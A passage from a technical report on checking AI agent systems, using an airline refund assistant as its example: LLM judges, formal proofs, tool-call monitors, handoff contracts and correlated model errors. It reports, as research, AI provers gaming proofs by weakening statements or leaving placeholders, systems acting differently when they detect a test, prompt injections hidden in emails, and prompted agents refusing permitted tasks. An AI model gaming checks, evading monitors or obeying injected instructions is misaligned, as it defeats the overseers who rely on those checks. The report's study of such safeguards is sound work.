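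In the review by Li and colleagues, 13 studies reported agreement with experts of 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten reported κ values of 0.59 to 0.88. One judge had a κ of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. The airline should therefore plant subtle errors in some drafts and see whether its judge flags them.

Judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that compared answers to legal questions with the official ones was strict, accepting 85% of correct answers and rejecting 97% of wrong ones. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged 50 responses. It accepted 16 that a clinician had rejected and rejected only one that the clinician had accepted. Three other models were also too lenient.

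The official answers probably helped the legal judge. Huang and colleagues found that models with access to the right answers agreed with people more than 98% of the time on mathematics problems, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule. Developers can use such judges on test cases, but a live refund request doesn't come with a right answer, and the policy passages are only a partial substitute.

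Judges can also favor longer answers, the first answer in a pair or their own writing. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and specialists compared answers from several AI tools. GPT-5.5 preferred its own answers so strongly that its ranking of the tools had a correlation of −0.20 with the specialists' ranking. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can hide which model wrote an answer and vary the order, but this doesn't hide the style. According to work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), judges may prefer any familiar text, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias.

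The evidence on using several judges is mixed. Li and colleagues found that panels of different models had some of the highest agreement rates, but those rates came from separate studies with different tasks. In the medical study of 50 responses, adding judges didn't bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. Voting can't correct errors that most of the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of judge and describes them in its title as "Wrong in the Same Places".

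### Human review

Human review is usually the most expensive check, and researchers often treat it as the standard for the others, but experts frequently disagree with each other. In the medical study, two independent clinicians had a κ of only 0.47. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which compared pairs of research reports, a judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of models matched the original expert scores better than a second panel of experts did.

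These results are a good reason to use strong models to score such work in bulk, but they don't show that the scores are right. Low agreement among experts can mean that the solution specification is ambiguous, in which case how good a judge appears depends on which expert it is compared with. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

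Song recommends having at least two experts label the same sample of cases independently, and returning to the contract if they keep disagreeing. Under R8, for example, a request goes to staff if the customer mentions an illness. If two employees disagree about whether this covers a customer's sick child, the airline needs to reword the rule, because a better judge wouldn't settle the question.

The airline also has to decide which drafts its staff should review. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the better judge rejects 115, of which 70 are wrong and 45 are correct, so reviewing the rejected drafts is an efficient way to recover the correct ones. But the judge also accepts 30 wrong drafts among the other 885, and staff who review only rejected drafts will never find them. A random sample of 100 accepted drafts would contain about three errors on average. If several of these errors involve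 the same situation, such as flights that the airline itself cancelled, the airline can often write a rule in code that catches similar errors at almost no cost.

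## Using formal specifications and proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests and judges check only the outputs they are given. For example, before putting its payment code into use, an airline could prove that the code never refunds more than the fare. Someone first has to write this requirement as a formal specification. A person or a model then has to write a proof that the code meets the specification, in enough detail for a program called a proof checker to verify every step.

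### What a proof checker guarantees

Written formally, the two conditions for sorting are:

- **Ordered:** for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].
- **Same elements:** for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input).

Without the second condition, a function that always returns an empty list has a very short, valid proof, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The checker correctly accepts the proof, since the function meets the specification. Adding a rule that the output must be as long as the input wouldn't fix this, because a function could still return 0, 0, 0 for the input 3, 1, 4. The second condition rules out both functions because it counts each value, and 3 appears once in that input but in neither output.

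In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and the accepted axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. According to Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, the guarantee depends on the statement, the permitted axioms and the kernel. An AI prover could avoid proving the original statement by weakening it, adding a convenient axiom or leaving in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Their system therefore locks the statement before the prover starts and rejects files that contain placeholders or unapproved axioms.

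Dafny and Verus, two other verification tools, use an automated solver for most of the proof. This saves work, but the developer may have to add hints or restructure the program when the solver can't complete the proof.

### Programs that come with proofs

A supplier can deliver a program together with a proof, which is called proof-carrying code. The buyer runs a proof checker instead of trusting the supplier. Few suppliers have done this, because writing proofs took so much labor. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, predicted that AI would dramatically reduce this labor, perhaps to the point where people write only specifications.

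Success rates depend heavily on how much the model has to write. *P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the model writes only the proof, the program and the proof, or the specification, program and proof. The table uses the same three groups for results from Ganguly and colleagues, Bursuc and colleagues, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) and *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

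| Benchmark and date of result | What the model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, October 2026 | Proof | 100% |
| DafnyBench, June 2026 | Proof | 92.7% |
| AEGIS, October 2026 | Proof | 52.7% |
| Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | Program and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| VeriContest (LeetCode problems), November 2026 | Specification, program and proof | 7.8% |

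The problems, models and time limits differ, so the rows show a pattern rather than a ranking. The 2025 paper that introduced VERINA reported a best result of 4.9%, and the company Harmonic reached 96.8% the same year. Ganguly and colleagues reached 100% with an unmodified Claude model that delegates parts of a proof to copies of itself. Their figure and Harmonic's also count proofs that a statement is false. Of 600 conditions from industrial software, Ganguly and colleagues' system proved 588 and refuted nine. A refutation is useful because it points to an error or a gap in the code or its annotations.

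AEGIS is harder because its programs are ordinary Rust code translated into Lean. Proofs must account for details that a mathematical version leaves out, such as whether a sum can overflow a 32-bit integer. The system had 30 minutes for each statement. A model wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

### When "verified" means little

A verifier may accept most programs because their specifications require very little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for generating verified Python with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny checked basic properties such as termination but not whether the program returned the right answer. The earlier method never asked for postconditions, so the mistake was to report the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness.

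Requiring a postcondition helps, but the postcondition can be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In the researchers' own system, every verified program had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% to 14.8% of fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, and errors in translation or in the tests could explain others.

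A developer can catch some weak specifications by testing the specification itself. For the sorting example, a developer would give an empty list as the answer for 3, 1, 4 and check whether the specification rejects it. Vempaty and colleagues converted postconditions into runnable checks and tried them on right and wrong answers. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed the tests, only 535 also had specifications that passed this check and a related one.

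*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a good specification helps models resolve 500 real software issues. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of them without help. When it wrote its own formal specification first, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification tool. When it was given a correct specification, it resolved about 95%. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%.

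The model that wrote the correct specifications had seen the right fix and the hidden tests, which a developer facing a new issue wouldn't have. The specifications probably helped partly by settling questions that the issue had left open, which is what a statement specification should do.

A structured specification in English raised the test score further, to 97.8%, but the rate fell to 80.0% when auditors looked for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the official fix. Patches written from formal specifications fell only to about 94%, under a different check of whether the code met the specification and matched the submitted patch. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap. But the comparison favors the formal versions, because a patch could pass the second check and still differ from the official fix in behavior the specification doesn't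 cover.

Models have more trouble deciding what to specify than proving it. When Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from the issue and the code, 56% passed an audit by other model instances. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the required behavior, as the sorting specification does without its second condition.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Nobody can prove that a language model will always word a refund decision correctly, but its tool calls are easier to constrain. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, so a formula can refer to them exactly. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, express the rule "cancel a reservation only after looking up that same reservation" roughly like this:

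∀c₁: Cancel(x). ∃c₂: Lookup(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

For every call c₁ that cancels a reservation x, there must be a call c₂ that looks up a reservation x′. The symbol ≺ means that c₂ happened before c₁, and x = x′ means that both calls concern the same reservation. Without x = x′, an agent could look up one reservation and then cancel every other one without breaking the rule.

The formula doesn't require the agent to act on what the lookup returned. A separate rule covers one such case by requiring that a check for "no flights flown" on the same reservation returned "true". Another rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, so the agent can't make one up.

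Soteria, the researchers' system, applies such rules twice. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan with branches, such as "cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, otherwise decline". Dafny then checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan never gets stuck. In the paper's example, Dafny rejects a plan that looks up the reservation and its age but never checks whether the customer has already flown. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent what it can do instead.

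He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed.

| Tasks | No safeguard, all completions | No safeguard, completions without a violation | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria recorded no violations in any test, but this is limited evidence because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The completion rates are better evidence, since a monitor could avoid every violation by blocking everything. On the file tasks, Soteria finished fewer tasks than the unguarded agent but finished more without breaking the rules. It raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

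Verified plans alone did not keep agents from breaking rules. With the monitor off, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. Some plans had not passed every check. Agents can also depart from a plan that did pass, and the proof then no longer covers what they do.

### Separating the agent's duties from its environment's

An agent can follow its rules and still do harm if another system gives it false information. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore divides each contract into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. A refund contract might assume that the policy service supplies valid authorization and guarantee that the agent pays no more than the authorized amount. If the assumption fails, the record shows that the fault began outside the agent. Software can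 evaluate both parts without a model, whereas Song's behavior contracts list their conditions in ordinary language.

The contracts use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "No refund until a policy check" becomes:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The second half allows sessions with no refund. Software turns each formula into a small state machine that reads one call at a time, so it can block a bad call or score a recorded run. No single call can break a rule such as "confirm every refund eventually", because the agent could always confirm later. For such a rule, the state machine can only remind the agent and record a failure if the session ends without a confirmation.

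Xiao and colleagues compared their system with three alternatives on customer-service tasks in seven domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The advantage grew with the number of rules. When tasks had ten or more rules, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, because it refused too often. With a weaker model, the contracts still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed fewer permitted ones.

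The contracts missed more in other tests. They caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, and the researchers attribute the rest to missing rules. On recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other data, the contracts cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks they missed involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent put the harmful text in its own reply.

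A formal rule can also precisely measure something unimportant. In another set of recorded runs, Claude 3.7 broke a policy rule in nearly every successful run, usually by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The people who wrote the policy would have to decide whether that matters.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Stoica and colleagues observed in 2024 that some of AI's most impressive results were in problem solving and reasoning, where clear specifications are easier to write. The clearest example is mathematics with machine-checked proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the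 P ≠ NP problem. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). All of these proofs have Lean versions.

These results fit the claim that AI advances fastest where people can check solutions exactly, but they don't establish it. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof a day before the Lean version existed, so Lean confirmed a finished proof. Exact checks may have helped train the models, but they also make progress easier to recognize, since nobody has to spend months deciding whether a proof is right. Progress has also been fast on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. An exact check doesn't make a task easy, as the unproved half of AEGIS shows.

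Mathematicians had also stated both problems precisely decades earlier, so the models only had to supply the solution, as in the top rows of the benchmark table. Most software projects begin without a precise problem statement, so these proofs are weak evidence that AI will soon produce verified software from an ordinary request.

### What a proof leaves open

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can show that a specification matches what people meant. Their proofs also rely on assumptions about existing functions that the new code calls. They tested these assumptions with many inputs but did not prove them. A proof that the airline's payment code never refunds more than the recorded fare has the same weakness, because the booking system may have recorded the wrong fare.

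This limit is central to the debate over "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a proof of safety, or a proven bound on the probability of harm, based on three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification.

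The best argument for the proposal is that tests can miss rare failures, and can mislead if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. A proof covers every case in the model, and a small checker can verify it without anyone understanding or trusting the AI that wrote it. Proofs used to take too much work for most purposes, but that objection is much weaker after the results of 2026. The world model doesn't have to be exact, because the proof still holds if the model allows for more outcomes than can really happen. Soteria is a small working example that uses tool descriptions as its world model and airline policy as its safety specification. It stops if a tool returns a result that contradicts the description.

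Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argue that the most serious threats involve parts of the world that nobody can model well enough. Engineers can describe what a payment tool does, but not how a new molecule will affect every human body or how a crowd will react to a message. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would forbid almost any useful action. Errors in the specification are also more dangerous when a capable system is searching for ways to satisfy it, because the system can find a solution that meets the specification but defeats its purpose, as with the function that returns an empty list. Opus 4.8's specifications failed the audit 44% of the time on software repairs that averaged 14 lines, and a definition of harm to people would be far harder to write.

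The proposal is therefore most convincing for closed digital systems, where a known set of tools limits what can happen. The airline could prove that every path through a refund plan respects the price limit in R4. But R8 requires a request to be transferred to staff if the customer mentions an illness, and a model has to decide whether a message does. A formula can require the transfer once the model marks the message as mentioning an illness, but it can't guarantee that the model marked it correctly.

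## Joining components and estimating the reliability of the whole

A proof about the airline's payment code doesn't cover the components that determine what it pays. Even if every component meets its own contract, the system can fail because one component delivers something that the next can't safely use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs that attributed 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the models' limits. This suggests that the connections between components should have their own specifications, although the categories are broad and a stronger model might have avoided some of the failures.

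### Matching each component to the next

When component A passes its work to component B, A's postcondition must be enough to satisfy B's precondition:

postcondition of A ∧ handoff rule ⇒ precondition of B

The handoff rule covers the transfer itself, for example that nobody changes the booking while the request is on its way.

The refund assistant's basic retriever fails this test. It returns passages that seem relevant to the customer's message, but the drafting model needs passages from the current policy. Requiring document dates fixes this, because the assistant can then treat an old policy as unavailable under R7.

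*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists three further conditions. The data types must match, since a payment tool that expects a number can't read "three hundred dollars". The permissions must agree, so the drafting model can't be allowed to promise a travel voucher if the payment tool's contract forbids vouchers. And a component that recovers from an error must still deliver what the next one needs. A retriever that times out and uses a saved copy of the policy has recovered, but the copy may be out of date. Ordinary tests can easily miss this because the fallback rarely runs.

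In conventional software, a compiler can check some of these conditions before the program runs. Language models often exchange plain text, which has no type to check. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the meaning of the text can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. For example, "the rule probably applies" can become "the rule applies", and then "the customer is entitled to a refund".

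### What to put in a handoff

Song tries to prevent such drift by giving facts and guesses separate fields in every handoff. The component that receives a guess may not treat it as a fact until it has found independent evidence. Suppose a customer cancels a ticket five hours after booking it and writes, "I have to be at the hospital that week." The drafting model's handoff might look like this:

| Part | Content |
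|---|---|
| Known facts | The booking record shows a paid, unflown $300 ticket, booked at 10:00 and cancelled at 15:00 the same day. |
| Open guesses | The customer may be ill, in which case R8 applies. They may also be visiting someone or working there. |
| Gaps in the evidence | The policy search did not cover partner airlines' rules. |
| Authority | Propose a refund of up to $300. Do not send money. |
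| Owner of the payment | Only the payment tool may send money. |
| Limits on the run | Retry once within 30 seconds, then pass the request to staff. Keep the same request number so that a retry can't pay twice. |

Delegation must not add authority. In Song's method, a helper agent may do only what the calling agent and the original user are both allowed to do, and software outside the models determines these permissions at every handoff. Otherwise, a customer allowed to see only their own booking could see other people's through a helper with wider database access.

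The same principle applies to spending. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Under the paper's contracts, the budgets an agent hands out must fit within its own. Software has to enforce the limit because, according to research the paper cites, models often exceed a tight budget that appears only in the prompt.

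A guess is useful only if some component acts on it. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes training a single agent to state its confidence more accurately. On questions that require several linked facts, the agent's Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) improved from 0.43 to 0.21, but its accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy improved much more when a second agent received the stated confidence and acted on it by searching further or revising the answer. In the example above, the assistant should respond to the open guess by asking the customer a question or calling a member of staff.

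### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a request succeeds only if all four stages of a system succeed, and each stage succeeds 95% of the time. If the stages fail independently, the request's success rate is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%.

Without that assumption, the stage rates give only a range. Out of 100 requests, each stage fails on five. In the worst case no two stages fail on the same request, so 20 requests fail and 80 succeed. In the best case all four fail on the same five, and 95 succeed. For m stages with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the general rule is:

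max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

The lower bound holds because the share of requests with at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the failure rates. The upper bound holds because the chain can't succeed more often than its weakest stage. Both extremes are possible, so the stage rates alone can't narrow the range.

| Chain | If failures are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
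|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stages at 95% | 81.5% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 stages at 75% | 31.6% | 0% | 75% |
| 20 stages at 99% | 81.8% | 80% | 99% |
| 20 stages at 95% | 35.8% | 0% | 95% |

Suppose each of four stages succeeds on 75 requests in 100 and fails on the other 25. If no two stages fail on the same request, the failures cover all 100 requests, and no request gets through all four stages.

Failures tend to cluster on hard requests, so a chain's true success rate is often higher than the product of its components' rates. In the main experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of a model succeeded on 60.6% and 62.9% of tasks. The product of these rates is 38.1%, but the two copies succeeded together on 59.7% of tasks. The paper sometimes describes multiplication as unsafe for pipelines in general, although its own proof shows that the product is a safe underestimate for a two-stage chain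 whose failures cluster.

Multiplying the stages' success rates is exact if each rate is measured on requests that all earlier stages handled correctly, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The airline should therefore test its drafting model on passages that the retriever returned. A rate measured on hand-picked passages may be too high.

### What voting assumes

Clustered failures, by contrast, weaken redundancy, where several components do the same job so that one can make up for another's mistake. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% still get through.

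Voting uses the same idea. Suppose five models answer a question and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, base a system on this calculation. The system divides a task into small actions, gives each action to several models, groups similar answers and chooses from the largest group. They report that up to 13 votes from models with a 5% error rate reduce errors to 3.4 per million, the limit in the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, and that this makes the system 14,700 times more reliable than one model.

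According to the paper's appendix, the error figures were calculated with the binomial formula, not counted from real errors. Confirming a rate of 3.4 errors per million with 95% confidence would require checking about 880,000 actions and finding no errors, and the paper gives no sample size. The calculation is also off, because the formula gives about 1 error per million for 13 independent votes, not 3.4.

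The result also depends on the models' errors being almost completely independent. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. With that correlation, their formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of about 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. By the same formula, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005 for the result to hold, although they state that the system could tolerate 0.99. Voting also stops as soon as three of the first five answers match, so the system accepts a wrong answer if three models share it.

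*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives much better evidence for a narrower claim. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made them all without an error. In earlier experiments, single models had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

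MAKER gives each move to a fresh model call and samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is 34%. Raising k to 4 increases it to 99%. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers, because a format error can be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too.

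The method requires that the task is already divided into steps and that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. If p is 0.4 and k is 4, voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 16%. This could easily happen with the airline's phrase "within a day". If 60% of samples take it to mean the same calendar day, voting makes that reading more likely to win. Patel and colleagues also found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed knowledge that none of the models had.

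### How often two copies fail together

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published a direct test of independence. They ran 18,000 small retail and financial tasks, called missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. Two agents worked in sequence on each mission, and ordinary code scored each agent to avoid errors from an LLM judge.

The first agent always used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second used either another copy of Mistral Small, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each combination ran on 6,000 missions.

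| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. With two copies of one model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions and both failed on 2,177, an overlap of about 90%. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 means no association.

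Changing the model reduced the association significantly, but it remained very strong. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference. The overlap was higher with the other vendor's model than with Ministral, but this is misleading because Ministral is weaker and often failed alone, which lowers its overlap. The odds ratio corrects for different failure rates, and the gap between 131 and 107 could be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that a different vendor would help, and they report that the results did not support this. With only one alternative model from each vendor, the study can't show that vendors never matter.

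In a sequence, a bad result from the first agent can also cause the second to fail. The researchers therefore ran smaller tests in which the agents worked separately. Two copies of the same model still had an overlap of about 83%, so bad handoffs can't explain most of the effect.

All three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and one is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the software library used in the study. They recorded their predictions before collecting the main results, but only in their own code repository. The models were also mid-sized and failed on more than a third of missions. In a pairing of stronger models, Grok 4.5 as the first agent failed on only 1.7% of missions and Mistral Small as the second failed on 5.9%, with an overlap of 29%. But Mistral failed every time Grok did, so their failures were still far from independent.

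### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and both miss a share x. At least one of them misses 20% − x. With an overlap of 90%:

x / (20% − x) = 0.9, so x = 18% / 1.9 ≈ 9.5%

A second copy of the reviewer would reduce missed errors from 10% to 9.5%, whereas the calculation that assumes independent failures predicts 1%. The overlap between the agents' failures depends partly on how often they fail, so it may not be exactly the same for reviewers that miss 10% of errors. The last column therefore repeats the calculation with the measured odds ratio.

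| Second reviewer | Both miss, using the overlap | Both miss, using the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Same model | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Different model, different vendor | 8.9% | 7.5% |

The two methods differ by at most 1.4 points, and both are far from 1%. A different model is a better second reviewer than another copy of the same model, but neither helps nearly as much as an independent reviewer would.

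Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns when they compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often on the study's two question sets. A vendor effect this small would be easy to miss in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

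*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in both groups, because an unlikely event increases every forecaster's error at once.

Even unrelated methods can fail on the same cases. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two conventional machine-learning classifiers that were each wrong in 19% to 20% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. These classifiers don't share a language model, so some of the overlap probably comes from cases that are hard for any method.

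Shared information can do even more damage than shared models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates panels of three reviewers that fail if two of them are wrong. A fault in what the reviewers retrieved raised the panel's failure rate from 0.7% to 96.7%. If the airline gives three different models the same outdated policy, they will probably agree on a wrong refund. Discussion can also turn separate mistakes into a false consensus (Huang, Li and colleagues, *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, 2026). Reviewers should therefore give their verdicts before they see each other's.

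The airline would gain more from checks that work in different ways. Code that compares the refund with the booking record avoids the risk that a language model might misread the policy, but a model can detect that a customer mentioned an illness. The airline can also use the planted errors that test one judge to measure how much a second reviewer adds. If each misses 20 of 200 errors, and 18 of those are the same, the second reviewer catches only two that the first missed.

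### A contract with probabilities

A contract that an agent must always obey is hard to apply to a stochastic system. In an earlier paper on agent behavioral contracts, Varun Bhardwaj proposed a contract with three numbers, (p, δ, k). It divides the rules into hard ones, which the agent may never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies the contract if, in sessions that meet the preconditions:

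1. With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the whole session.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the airline chooses (0.95, 0.2, 2) and writes five soft rules about tone and layout. In at least 95% of sessions, the assistant must never break a hard rule, such as the price limit in R4. Also in at least 95% of sessions, whenever it breaks more than one soft rule at once, it must return to breaking at most one within two steps. The two conditions can fail in different sessions, so the contract guarantees only that both hold in at least 90% of sessions. This is the same lower bound as for a chain of two stages that each succeed 95% of the time.

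The earlier paper tested single agents in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery from broken soft rules ranged from 17% to 100%, so a developer who relies on recovery should measure it for the chosen model.

To combine two agents, the earlier paper multiplies their probabilities of success by the probability that the handoff rule holds, and adds their permitted deviations δ. Two agents at 95% and a handoff at 98% give 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 88.4%. The multiplication assumes that, after a proper handoff, the second agent's success doesn't depend on how the first one worked. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tests this kind of assumption, and its results are the reason for the certificate below.

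### A guaranteed floor from joint results

Bounds that don't assume independence are often too wide to use, but counts of how often components succeed together can narrow them. Suppose three stages each succeed on 60% of requests. These rates alone allow for a chain that never succeeds. But suppose tests also show that each pair of stages succeeds together on 46.5% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, stage 1 succeeds on 600. Stage 2 succeeds on 465 of those 600, and stage 3 succeeds on 465 of them, though not necessarily the same ones. The two groups must share at least 465 + 465 − 600 = 330 requests, so all three stages succeed together on at least 33% of requests.

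Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a certificate:

1. Run the components on the same set of missions and record which ones succeed.
2. Count how often each component, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds.
3. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough that all the intervals are right together with 95% confidence.
4. Consider every way of distributing successes and failures that fits the intervals, and find the one in which all components succeed least often. That lowest rate is the guaranteed floor.

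The last step is to solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. In a test of four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, the single and pair rates gave a floor of 24.55%. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16%. All four copies succeeded on 53.3% of missions, so both floors are cautious. The system was unchanged, and the floor rose because the second calculation used more of the same data.

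Another method, fitting a standard statistical model of how failures depend on each other, can overestimate the system's reliability. For the three-stage example, such a model estimates a success rate of 39.2%, although the true rate could be as low as 33.0%. In simulations of this worst case, the model's supposed lower bound was above the true rate in 128 of 200 trials with 250 missions each, and in 198 of 200 trials with 2,000 missions each, because more data moved the bound closer to the model's incorrect estimate.

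The certificate is valuable when developers have tested parts of a system together but not the whole, and less useful when they can run the whole system. In the test with four copies, every copy ran on every mission, so the researchers could count the missions on which all four succeeded. That count gives a lower bound of about 50% at the same confidence level, well above the certificate's 41%. The certificate also becomes impractical for long chains, because the number of success and failure patterns doubles with each component, from 16 for four components to more than a quadrillion for 50.

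The guarantee applies only to the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of components used in the test, and it assumes that one mission's outcome doesn't affect another's. If the airline installs a new drafting model, it has to collect the counts again to get a new floor.

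## Testing a system whose outputs vary

The joint success rates in the certificate came from hundreds of runs. A single run is much weaker evidence. If the airline tests its refund assistant on one request, the assistant has a 50% chance of passing even if it handles such requests correctly only half the time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

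### Where the variation comes from

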